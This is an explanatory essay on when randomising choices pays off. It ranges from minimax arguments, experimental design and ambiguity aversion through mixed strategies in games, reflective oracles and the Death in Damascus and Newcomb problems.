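Computer scientists mostly use the principle to prove that a task is hard even for randomised algorithms, since they need only find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm does badly. Fortnow notes that it works best for tasks like this one, where the cost is the amount of information read. It is less useful for running time, and whether random bits speed up computation is a separate question. The hardest distribution also depends on the permitted error rate, because a distribution that is hard at one rate may be easy at another (Ben-David and Blais, 2020, *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*).

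The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who took Aaronson's side in 2014, accepts that an agent with a single probability distribution never needs to randomise, but he doubts that software designers should rely on such a distribution. Programmers build large systems from components that each have to work in many settings. If a component works well only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, nobody can check from a single input whether they do. Every program that uses the component, directly or indirectly, then has to meet the same condition. A worst-case guarantee avoids these problems. His argument is consistent with the proof, but it gives a reason why someone writing software for strangers might not want to build her own prior into it.

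### Randomised experiments

An experimenter can be in a similar position, because readers of her results may not share her prior. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which patients get the new treatment, so the trial is a mixture of fixed lists of patients. By the proof, an expected-utility maximiser would do at least as well by choosing the best list directly. In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) cite the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 work on this difficulty and add that the standard theory can't account for how strongly researchers prefer randomised trials.

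In 1990, Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld distinguished experiments to learn, in which the experimenter has only her own beliefs to consider, from experiments to prove, in which she has to convince other people. As the previous section described, *Randomization in Experimental Design* disputes the case against lotteries even for an experimenter working alone.

Having to convince someone else isn't enough to justify a lottery. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) considers trials in which someone other than the experimenter, such as a regulator, will act on the data. If the experimenter knows the rule the regulator will apply to the data, she can take it as given and choose the design with the highest expected utility by her own beliefs. Some fixed list of treatment assignments will then do at least as well as a lottery, unless the regulator gives credit for the lottery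 itself.

Banerjee and colleagues get a different answer by giving the experimenter an audience whose members have different priors. After the trial, she must either treat the whole population or treat nobody. She rates a design by

λ × (expected success rate under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected success rate under any prior in the audience)

If λ is 1, she is an expected-utility maximiser, so some fixed list is at least as good as any lottery. For almost every prior under which all the data points are useful, one fixed list is strictly best, and it stays best if she gives the audience a small enough weight.

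With a larger weight on the audience and enough patients, a lottery is strictly better. Suppose a fixed list gives the drug to half the patients. One sceptic thinks the drug would either always work or never work for people like those in the other half, with equal probability, and that every other success rate is 1/2. If she knew which was true, she would treat everybody in the first case, for a success rate of 3/4, and nobody in the second, for a rate of 1/2, so her expected success rate would be 5/8. But the trial never gives the drug to those patients, so she learns nothing and expects only 1/2.

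The sceptic's loss from the fixed list is 1/8, and some member of the audience could have a similar complaint about any other fixed list. A lottery would probably give the drug to about half of the patients the sceptic cares about, and she would soon see whether it worked. If the experimenter gives herself and the audience equal weight, every fixed list falls at least 1/16 short of the ideal. The best lottery falls short by at most 1/√N, where N is the number of patients, so it must be better once N is above 256. If the audience has a weight of only 0.1, the same calculation guarantees this only above 6,400 patients.

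These results assume that the sceptic's prior doesn't depend on how the lottery turns out. Banerjee and colleagues mention that Maximilian Kasy assumed the opposite in 2016. In his model an adversary sees the list first and then picks the prior that makes it look worst, so randomising is useless. Yudkowsky made the same change by giving the adversary a copy of the random bits. The guarantee is about what members of the audience could expect before the draw. They do see the list eventually, and one of them may then find it as uninformative as a badly chosen fixed list.

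In a 2004 study, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer sorted schools by administrative unit and then assigned them to groups in alphabetical order rather than by lottery. The economist Angus Deaton criticised this, although a later paper argued that it allowed valid conclusions. A school's name may well have nothing to do with its pupils' results, and if so, alphabetical order is as independent of the state as a lottery. Banerjee and colleagues object that some sceptic may think otherwise. The experimenter needs a source that everyone in the audience accepts as independent, which is a stricter requirement than independence itself.

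Researchers often draw several random lists and keep the one that best balances the two groups for age, sex and other traits. Banerjee and colleagues show that choosing the best of K lists limits the loss to 2√(ln K / N) under any prior. With 10,000 patients and 100 lists, the limit is about 0.04. If K is as large as 2ᴺ, however, the experimenter will get virtually the same list every time, and the guarantee disappears.

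### When the probabilities are unknown

The traveller in the previous section knew only that the probability of a delay was between 0.2 and 0.7. Each flight guaranteed her an expected utility of 0.3, and a fair coin guaranteed 0.425. She can do better with a biased coin. If the probability of a delay is d, the fast flight is worth 1 − d and the slow one 0.2 + 0.5d. Choosing the fast flight with probability 1/3 gives

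⅓(1 − d) + ⅔(0.2 + 0.5d) = 7/15 ≈ 0.467

The terms in d cancel, so the coin is worth 0.467 to her whatever the probability of a delay. A coin with any other bias guarantees her less.

In *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) investigate which rules for choosing under risk can favour a lottery. When the probabilities are known, expected utility never does, and neither do most risk measures common in finance. One exception is a rule that penalises results below the option's own average. They apply it to a manager choosing between five projects, each equally likely to do well or badly. The best single project has a risk score of −0.53, where lower is better. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% lowers the score to −0.69.

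When the probabilities are unknown and the agent judges by the worst case, randomising helps much more often. Delage and colleagues prove that for any risk measure of this kind that meets a mild continuity condition, there is some decision in which a lottery beats every fixed choice. In one of their examples, an urn contains balls of K colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they don't. Whatever colour she names, every ball might be that colour, so her worst case is a certain loss of $1. If she rolls a fair K-sided die to choose the colour, she wins with probability (K − 1)/K however the urn is filled. With ten colours, her expected gain is $0.80.

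In another version of the manager's problem, the probability that each project does badly can rise, but the total shift in these probabilities is limited. The best single project then guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million. (Delage and colleagues say this is project 5, but by their figures it is project 1.) A lottery over projects 3, 4 and 5 guarantees an expected $1.48 million. It guarantees more because the three projects can't all have their worst odds at once, and a diversified portfolio would benefit in the same way.

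The player with the urn loses her guarantee once she sees the die, just as the traveller did when her friend told her how the coin had landed. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) describes an agent who avoids this kind of randomising because it gives her more uncertain events to think about without protecting her against any of them.

### Is this still expected utility?

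None of these agents is an expected-utility maximiser. They all violate the first premise of the proof, so a worst-case agent that prefers to flip a coin is not a counterexample to the claim that expected-utility maximisers never need to.

One could object further that the traveller doesn't need a new theory. Her biased coin guarantees 7/15. If the probability of delay is 8/15, each flight is also worth 7/15, so a maximiser who believed in that probability would be willing to toss the same coin. This is the minimax theorem again, with 8/15 in the role of Ian's distribution. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) uses a theorem of Wald's to generalise the point. An agent who can randomise and commit to the result can always choose consistently with maximising expected utility.

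Howard Raiffa had used a similar argument in 1961 against people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Suppose one bet wins with a known probability of 49%, and another wins if the agent correctly names the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first bet. But an agent who tosses a coin to decide which colour to name wins the second with probability 50%, whatever is in the urn. She must have a coin and stick to the result. If the result is red and she can still change her mind, she will go back to the 49% bet if she judges by the worst case.

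The reply is that 8/15 comes from the values of the flights, not from the traveller's beliefs, since she has no single probability for a delay. If the slow flight were worth 0.8 instead of 0.7 when there is a delay, the two flights would be tied at a probability of 1/2. A small change in how much she dislikes airports would therefore change her supposed belief about the weather. Ben-David and Blais found similarly that the hardest distribution for algorithms changes with the permitted rate of error. A maximiser's probabilities are supposed to stay the same whatever is at stake, so a prior that we work out separately for each decision explains the traveller's choices without describing her beliefs.

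She could just pick a probability. If she picked 0.45, the middle of her range, the fast flight would be worth 0.55 to her and the biased coin still 0.467. By that standard, she gives up about 0.083 for the guarantee, and Yudkowsky would say that she is protecting herself against an adversary who doesn't exist. She might answer that she has no more reason to pick 0.45 than 0.6, which would make the slow flight the better choice. Under expected utility theory, she can't leave the probability unsettled, because she must average over the possible probabilities to get a single number.

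## Opponents who reason about your choice

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put a coin on the table, heads or tails up, and reveal them at the same moment. Zollman calls the players Ann and Bob. If the coins match, Ann wins 1 from Bob, and if they differ, Bob wins 1 from Ann. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob plays heads | Bob plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
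| Ann plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices. If both play heads, Bob would do better with tails. If Bob plays tails, Ann would do better with tails too, and then Bob would want to go back to heads. But John Nash proved in 1950 that under weak conditions every game has an equilibrium if the players may use mixtures.

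Let p be the probability that Ann plays heads and q the probability that Bob does. Ann's expected payoff is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and Bob's is the same number with the opposite sign. If q is above 1/2, Ann does best with p = 1, but then Bob would switch to q = 0. The same thing happens in reverse if q is below 1/2. The only stable pair is p = q = 1/2, where both players expect 0.

Ann can secure that 0 without any help from Bob. If she tosses a fair coin, her expected payoff is 0 whatever he does, but if she settles on heads she may be certain to lose 1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Yao used for algorithms, covers every zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) with two players and finitely many acts. Let U(δ, β) be the first player's expected payoff when she uses the mixture δ and her opponent uses β. Then

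max over δ of min over β of U(δ, β) = min over β of max over δ of U(δ, β)

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the least her opponent can hold her to. In matching pennies both are 0. If the players could not randomise, the left side would be −1 and the right side 1, because whoever had to reveal a choice first would lose.

Suppose Ann wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. Surprisingly, her best guarantee then comes from playing heads only 1/3 of the time, which gives her an expected payoff of 1/3 whichever side Bob picks. If she played heads more often, Bob would avoid heads and she would seldom collect the 3.

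### Why toss the coin?

If Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann's expected payoff is 0 whether she plays heads, plays tails or tosses any coin of her own. She therefore has no reason to prefer her equilibrium strategy to any other, and neither does Bob if Ann tosses a fair coin. Both are indifferent between their options, as the traveller was when her two flights were tied.

A fixed choice would still upset the equilibrium, because it would give the other player a reason to change strategy. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) gives a parallel example from finance. If a price is equally likely to rise or fall, a trader who always holds one share has an expected gain of 0, but a market playing against the trader would do better if the price fell. Similarly, Ann loses nothing by always playing heads while Bob tosses a coin, but Bob would then do better to stop tossing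 it and play tails.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated an opponent's move like any other uncertain event. On this view, Ann should use everything she knows about Bob to assign probabilities to his moves, then choose the act with the higher expected utility. If she thinks he will play heads with probability 0.6, playing heads has an expected utility of 0.2 for her, and letting a fair coin decide has an expected utility of 0. Kadane and Larkey found that it then matters little whether a game is zero-sum, but whether it is played once or repeatedly matters more than game theorists had supposed.

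In a reply under the same title, Harsanyi (1982) objected that this advice ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players doubt each other's rationality, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

In matching pennies, what the players know about each other can determine what they believe. Suppose both are rational, and each knows that the other is rational and what the other believes. If Ann, who wins if the pennies match, thought Bob was more likely to play heads, she would play heads. Bob could work this out and would play tails. Ann could work that out too, so she couldn't have thought he was more likely to play heads. The same argument rules out every belief except that the other player is equally likely to play heads or tails.

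Harsanyi therefore explains where Ann's probability might come from, but doesn't give her a reason to toss a coin. If she believes Bob will play heads with probability 1/2, she is indifferent between playing heads, playing tails and tossing a coin. If she knows less about Bob but has noticed that he tends to play heads, following Kadane and Larkey's advice earns her more than the equilibrium strategy would.

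Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger used this kind of reasoning in 1995 to define an equilibrium by the players' beliefs. For them, Ann's mixture describes Bob's uncertainty about what she will do. She may already have decided on tails. As long as Bob gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and Ann does the same for his choice, both are choosing a best reply to their beliefs without tossing a coin. If the players' moves may also be correlated, more equilibria are possible, which matters for players who share a signal or a pair of entangled particles.

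This reading would have suited Aumann, whom Icard quotes as writing in 1987 that it is hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

### Hidden cards and private tastes

Suppose Ann tosses a coin the night before the game and writes down the result. She knows all day what she will play, which does her no harm if Bob hasn't seen the note. If he has seen it and she has forgotten what it says, she will lose. She is protected when Bob can't predict her choice, and her own ignorance adds nothing. Zollman concludes that mixed strategies in game theory are usually about making someone else uncertain, and rarely about being uncertain of one's own act.

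Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 that poker players can achieve this without a coin. In Zollman's simplified version of their game, two players each put $1 in the pot. The responder has a card with a number y between 0 and 1, which both players can see. The bettor has a card with a number x, which only the bettor can see and which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The bettor can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another $2. If the bettor bets, the responder can fold and lose $1, or call by adding $2, in which case the higher card wins.

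Suppose y is 0.6. The bettor should certainly bet when x is higher than that. But if the bettor never bets with a losing card, the responder will fold whenever there is a bet, and the bettor will lose an average of $0.20 a hand. If the bettor always bets, the responder will always call, and the bettor will lose $0.60. The best plan is to bluff with a fraction of the losing cards equal to

(1 − y) / 2y

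which is 1/3 here. (If y is below 1/3, the bettor should bluff every time.) One bet in three is then a bluff, so the responder expects to lose $1 whether she calls or folds. The bettor gains $0.20 a hand.

The bettor could carry out this plan by tossing a biased coin after seeing a losing card, but bluffing whenever x is below 0.2 and checking whenever it is between 0.2 and 0.6 works just as well. The bettor could even announce this rule, because the responder still wouldn't know the card. Bellman and Blackwell wrote that the player lets the game, "which furnishes a random card", do the bluffing. The card is already fixed when the betting starts, so the bettor needs only a card that the responder can't see.

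In this version, however, the responder needs a coin or some other private source of randomness. She should call half of the bets to stop the bettor from gaining by bluffing more often, but she can't use her card to decide which ones, because it is face up. If she called only when the third decimal of y was even, a bettor who knew her rule would know whether she was going to call. In Bellman and Blackwell's full game, her card is hidden as well, and neither player needs a coin.

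Professional players also vary their play according to things like their opponent's stack of chips or how long they have been at the table. Zollman knows of no formal analysis of this method. Unlike the hidden card, it stops working once the opponent discovers which things the player is using.

Harsanyi extended the idea to games without cards in 1973. In Zollman's version, each player has a slight taste for or against playing heads, and knows only their own taste. Ann gets an extra εa whenever she plays heads, and Bob gets an extra εb, where ε is a small number. Suppose a and b are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play either side, her taste determines her choice, so she plays heads if a is positive and tails if it is negative. Bob does the same with b. Each player's belief about the other is then correct, although neither has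 tossed a coin, and each strictly prefers the side they play instead of being indifferent.

The tastes don't have to be balanced. Zollman lets them range from −1 to 2, so that both players like heads more often than not. If ε is 0.1, Ann plays heads in equilibrium only when a is above about 0.46, and Bob only when b is above about 0.53. These thresholds offset the general liking for heads, so Ann plays heads about 51% of the time and Bob about 49%. As ε approaches 0, both frequencies approach 1/2. Harsanyi's purification theorem gives the same kind of result for most games and many distributions of tastes.

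Purification explains why players who always have a definite reason for their choice can look to an observer as if they are tossing coins. This only works in repeated play if their tastes change from one game to the next. If Ann had the same taste for heads every day, she would play it every day, and Bob would soon notice.

### What the opponent can find out

Whether Ann strictly gains by mixing depends on how much Bob can learn about her choice before he moves. Suppose he learns p but doesn't see how the coin lands. He will play tails if p is above 1/2 and heads if it is below, so Ann's expected payoff is

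−|2p − 1|

Her expected payoff is −1 if she always plays heads, −0.5 if she plays heads three times in four, and 0 if she tosses a fair coin. The fair coin is strictly better than either fixed choice because Bob's move depends on the mixture she picks, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

Zollman points out that this assumption can be implicit in the usual definition of equilibrium. If Bob's beliefs about Ann must be correct in every circumstance, they have to change whenever she considers changing her strategy, and Zollman asks whether Bob is supposed to be psychic. The assumption is less strange if Ann is a computer program and Bob can read her code.

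Even against such an opponent, Ann can use a hidden card instead of a coin. If she plays heads when the number on the card is above 1/2 and tails otherwise, Bob can know her rule without being able to predict her move. Her rule is a fixed choice, so she doesn't need to mix, and she gains from having information that Bob lacks.

Bob may instead have learned about her strategy only from her earlier moves. Zollman describes how the poker player Annie Duke faced this problem against Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed it. She stopped trying to outguess him, chose a strategy that limited her maximum loss, and won.

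Against a weaker learner, Ann can do better with a predictable pattern than with a coin. Suppose Bob always expects her to repeat her last move and plays the opposite side. If she switches sides every round, she wins every round after the first, while a fair coin would earn her 0 on average. If she is unsure how Bob learns, she can treat his method as part of the state and give each possible method a probability. The proof then applies because Bob reacts only to her moves and not to how she picked them, so some fixed plan for the whole series does at least as well as any mixture.

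She may be unable to find that plan or remember her place in it. Icard and Zollman both suggest that this is why randomising helps real players in repeated games. The coin then substitutes for memory and calculation. She also has to toss it again each round, and how many random bits she needs for a long series is a question about pseudorandom generators.

If Bob is only guessing, and nothing Ann does can affect his guess, mixing never strictly helps her. Her best fixed choice is worth |2q − 1|, which is never less than the 0 she expects from a fair coin. A forecaster whose guess is correlated with her choice is harder to deal with, because the option she leans towards is evidence of what he has guessed.

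Icard illustrates that worry with a penalty kick in football. A goalkeeper who has seen the kicker go right three times might expect right again, then suspect that the kicker has foreseen this, then wonder whether the kicker has foreseen that too. Neither player can settle on a prediction that further thought wouldn't change, and they have little time to decide. Icard thinks it reasonable for someone who has run out of time to take the option that looks best so far, which may be a coin toss with at least an even chance of picking the right side. He cites evidence that professional kickers and goalkeepers seem to mix their choices.

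### Programs that predict each other

The kicker's regress is worse for perfect reasoners, because they can't stop by running out of time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine two deterministic programs that play matching pennies and have access to each other's source code. If each can predict the other, Bob's program will do the opposite of whatever Ann's does, but Ann's will have predicted that and done something else. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither finishes.

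A single program can falsify any definite forecast it receives about its own output. Let M be a program that requests a forecast of whether it will return 1, then returns 0 if the forecast is yes and 1 if it is no.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question in one step. Theirs takes a number and a program, which may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the program returns 1 with a probability greater than the number, and no if the probability is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

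Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and the oracle answers yes with probability r. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is above 1/2, M returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. If r is below 1/2, it should always have answered yes. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, because M then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all such programs.

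An expected-utility maximiser can use the oracle to choose between two acts. It asks about a program whose probability of returning 1 is

(EU(act 1) − EU(act 0) + 1) / 2

with utilities between 0 and 1. This is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Ann's question amounts to whether Bob plays heads more than half the time, and Bob's to whether Ann plays heads less than half the time. The oracle can answer both consistently only if p = q = 1/2. More generally, agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads them to it.

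Separate calls to the oracle must give independent answers, even to the same question. Otherwise Bob could ask Ann's question himself and learn her move. So this construction requires fresh draws that the other player can't copy, but the oracle is a mathematical object, and the proof isn't about physical chance.

The randomness doesn't raise anyone's payoff. The oracle may randomise an agent's choice only when the two acts are tied, and then Ann would do just as well by playing heads with certainty against the same opponent. The random answer provides a forecast that stays true once the players know it. In the earlier case where Bob sees Ann's mixture, by contrast, the coin raised her expected payoff from −1 to 0.

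*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* points out that letting programs toss ordinary coins doesn't by itself allow anyone to predict every opponent's next move exactly, whereas a reflective oracle changes what the programs can compute.

Later work extends the oracle to agents that have to learn about each other. A Bayesian player is sure to learn to predict an opponent if her prior gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a grain of truth in 1993, and showed that players who have it eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game. It is hard to find a broad set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the strategies computable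 with a reflective oracle form such a set. It also shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce better and better approximations, although it can't compute how close they are.

In repeated matching pennies, Bayesian players of this kind who care little about later rounds end up playing each side about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, since a Bayesian always has a deterministic best reply. They explain that this reply may lie outside the set of strategies. They describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program in a list of all programs and plays the opposite of that program's more likely move. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one differs from this strategy in at least one round.

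Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that rational players almost never learn to predict each other in games like this. If a small random amount is added to the payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. Each must then either fail to predict the other or pass up a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. In their model, the oracle also has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two acts exactly equal in value, so a small disturbance wouldn't remove the tie.

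Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead of ordinary Bayesian choice when the players don't know what game they are in. Each agent draws a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one, acts on that hypothesis for a while and then draws again. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best reply approaches 1. Randomness has another purpose here, which is to make the agents explore possibilities that a strict maximiser might consider too risky to try.

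The need for a consistent answer also arises without an opponent. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers an ideal predictor that combines a whole class of hypotheses about a bit sequence, giving simpler ones more weight. Without a reflective oracle, the best such predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it must cover, and this remains true if both can use a more powerful deterministic oracle. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the class it predicts. It can also learn partial patterns, such as every second bit repeating the one before, even if no computable process generates the other bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle for agents that form beliefs about universes containing agents like themselves.

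Wyeth and colleagues' results about games assume that every player uses the same oracle. They call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. When a player's strategy is private, they see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to play an equilibrium. For example, someone whose opponent has usually played rock might naturally play paper.

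## Predictors: Death in Damascus and Newcomb's problem

A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that her name is in his appointment book for tomorrow. The book also gives a city, either Damascus or Aleppo. She will die if she is in that city tomorrow, but will live for many more years if she is in the other. Death filled in the book long ago and can't change it, but he is very good at predicting where people will go. This is Lu's retelling, in *On Dicing with Death*, of a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978.

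Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, also has a predictor, who examines a participant and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. She then has as long as she likes to decide whether to take only the opaque box or both.

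In both problems the choice is evidence about the state but doesn't cause it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts that evidence. It values an act by

V(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) U(a,s)

where p(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the plain p(s) for any state that the act can't influence, so its formula is the one from the umbrella example. Seeing someone carry an umbrella makes rain more likely in the evidential sense, but nobody stays dry by leaving the umbrella at home.

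Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that, under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. EDT recommends one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. CDT recommends both boxes at any accuracy, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

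CDT has more trouble with Death in Damascus. The more confident the woman is that she will go to Aleppo, the more likely she thinks it is that Death is waiting there, and the better Damascus looks. If she leans towards Damascus, Aleppo starts to look better for the same reason.

### A premise that fails

The proof that a fixed choice is enough assumed that the states have the same probabilities whichever mixture the agent chooses. Suppose instead that Death can foresee that the woman will toss a coin, and even which coin, but not how it will land. The value of a mixture δ is then

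W(δ) = Σₛ p(s | δ) Σₐ δ(a) U(a,s) = Σₐ δ(a) Σₛ p(s | δ) U(a,s)

This has the form of a weighted average over acts, but the inner sum is the value of act a when Death has predicted the mixture δ. That value can differ from the value of a when Death has predicted a itself, and the proof requires the two to be equal.

Let p be the probability that her coin sends her to Aleppo, and suppose Death always goes to the likelier city. Her chance of survival is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is 0 if she settles on either city, so the average for the two cities is also 0, but it is 1/2 if she tosses a fair coin. She would have the same chance of winning at matching pennies against an opponent who learns her probabilities before choosing.

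In matching pennies, Ann's mixture caused Bob's reply, but the woman's coin can't affect what Death wrote down long ago. Under CDT, p(s) therefore stays fixed, so the premise holds automatically and no mixture can be strictly better than every act it mixes. If she follows EDT, she can treat tossing the coin as one more act and use the probability of each state given that she tosses it, so she can strictly prefer the coin.

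As in matching pennies, the coin helps because the other party can't predict it. The woman's own uncertainty adds nothing. Zollman points out that she doesn't have to regret the toss once she knows the result. If Death made his prediction beforehand, her chance of survival is still 1/2 after she sees heads. If he could also read her mind after the toss, she would immediately want to toss again.

### Dicing with Death

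Arif Ahmed used this case against CDT in 2014, in an article called "Dicing with Death". A merchant offers the woman a fair coin for a small fee. If it lands heads she goes to Aleppo, and if it lands tails she stays in Damascus. Death may have predicted that she would accept the offer, but even he can't predict the toss. Lu reproduces Ahmed's table, in which survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee is Δ:

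| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

Let x be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo has an expected utility of 10x and staying in Damascus has 10(1 − x). The coin is fair and independent of Death's location, so its expected utility is 5 − Δ whatever x is, where Δ is the fee. The expected utilities of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is higher than the coin's for any positive fee. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin.

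EDT recommends paying a fairly large fee to use the coin. If Death is right 90% of the time about people who choose a city outright, each city is worth 1 under EDT, so the coin is better at any fee below 4.

Lu breaks Ahmed's argument into three premises:

1. CDT does not recommend paying for the coin.
2. Paying for the coin is the only rational choice.
3. A theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice can't be the correct theory.

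Nobody disputes the arithmetic behind the first premise. Lu and other defenders of CDT reject the second premise, or argue that the story leaves out something we would need to know before judging it.

### Reasoning oneself into a chance device

One reply is that the woman doesn't need the merchant. On an account of deliberation that Lu traces to Brian Skyrms, she starts with a probability for each possible act, calculates how good each act looks, and shifts some probability towards the better ones. She then recalculates, because her new inclinations are new evidence about Death. For example, if she starts 60% inclined to stay in Damascus and treats Death as nearly infallible, going to Aleppo is worth about 6 and staying about 4. She becomes less inclined to stay, and keeps adjusting until the two cities are tied at 5.

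At that point she gives each city a probability of 1/2 and the merchant's coin a probability of 0. The coin can't keep a positive probability, because the probability of a worse act always falls relative to that of a better one. If the journey to Aleppo itself lowered her utility by 1 unit, the process would stop with Damascus at 55%. EDT would then rank staying above going, since she will probably die in either city and can at least avoid the journey.

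Deliberation has left her undecided, but she still has to be in one of the cities tomorrow. Harper argued in 1986 that the only permissible option is the mixture at which her deliberation stopped. He wrote that such an agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", and she has no reason to pay for another one. James Joyce held in 2012 that she may instead pick either city, or a mixture of them, by any arbitrary means. Lu adds that if the merchant charges a penny, she could toss the penny instead of paying it.

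Harper also assumed that Death can't predict how this internal device will come out. Ahmed assumes that he can. *Dicing with death*, a blog post that shares its title with Ahmed's article, compares the average results for every combination of the two assumptions, with d for the fee:

| What Death can predict | CDT: remain undecided | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks the tie | 5 | 5 − d, by tossing the coin |
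| The coin but not how she breaks the tie | 5 | 0, if she settles on a city |
| How she breaks the tie but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d, by tossing the coin |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows and EDT in the third. EDT's result in the first two depends on not counting indecision among the woman's options. If she could deliberately remain undecided, knowing that Death couldn't foresee the outcome, EDT would rate that at 5 as well and wouldn't pay either. Ahmed's counterexample therefore needs the third row, where Death can foresee anything that happens in her head but not how the coin lands.

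According to the post, CDT may not recommend indecision there. If a woman knows that Death can foresee how she will break the tie, she knows that being undecided leads to certain death. Going straight to Aleppo and staying in Damascus both look better than that, but once she leans towards one, the other looks better still. If she is certain that she will pay for the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she would do better to save the fee and go straight to Aleppo. Every option, including indecision, therefore looks worse than some alternative once she expects to take it.

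This makes Ahmed's second premise less obvious. In the post's example, the fee is the loss of both arms. If she expects to give them up for the coin, walking to Aleppo would give her the same 1/2 chance of survival and leave her arms intact. It is possible that no option is rational, so ruling out the others doesn't show that tossing the coin is. The post suggests that decision theory may have nothing to recommend in such a case, or may need an extra rule for choosing between unstable options. Deciding to toss the coin does best on the post's own measure, which is how good each state of mind looks to someone in it.

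That last suggestion gives Ahmed much of what he wanted. An agent who uses the extra rule pays the merchant and survives half the time, but the formula for causal expected utility doesn't supply the rule. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon tries to explain some of these cases by the agent's aversion to risk, but says the general problem of how causalists should respond to unstable decisions is still open.

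### How could Death know?

Lu asks how Death could foresee her choice of city without being able to foresee a coin. Death might fit a statistical model to everything she has done before. Lu objects that meeting Death is a unique event, so even someone who has gone to Aleppo every Monday of her life might not go this time. Neal's work weakens this objection, because his predictors use data about how other people with similar characteristics chose. He argues this could plausibly give useful, though not near-perfect, accuracy. Death could likewise have learned from meeting many other people in Damascus.

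Death might instead simulate her reasoning. Lu replies that the simulation would reach only the point where the two cities are tied. After that, her choice will seem random to her, so Lu concludes that even a perfect simulation of her deliberation couldn't predict it.

That conclusion holds if Death simulates only her reasons. But something in her brain breaks the tie, and a simulation detailed enough to include it might let Death predict her choice. Someone else could know what she will do even if she doesn't. It would still be odd if Death could simulate a brain exactly but couldn't predict a coin toss. Ahmed stipulates that Death can't predict the toss by calling the coin indeterministic.

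Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick at the last moment, but it gives a small electric shock and leaves a scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper guesses by watching the kicker's muscles and face. Using the gadget makes that information useless, so CDT recommends it. In the second case, the goalkeeper makes his guess when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the kicker should not use the gadget here, because it can't affect a guess he has already made. On this view, people who want to buy the merchant's coin are confusing the second kind of case with the first.

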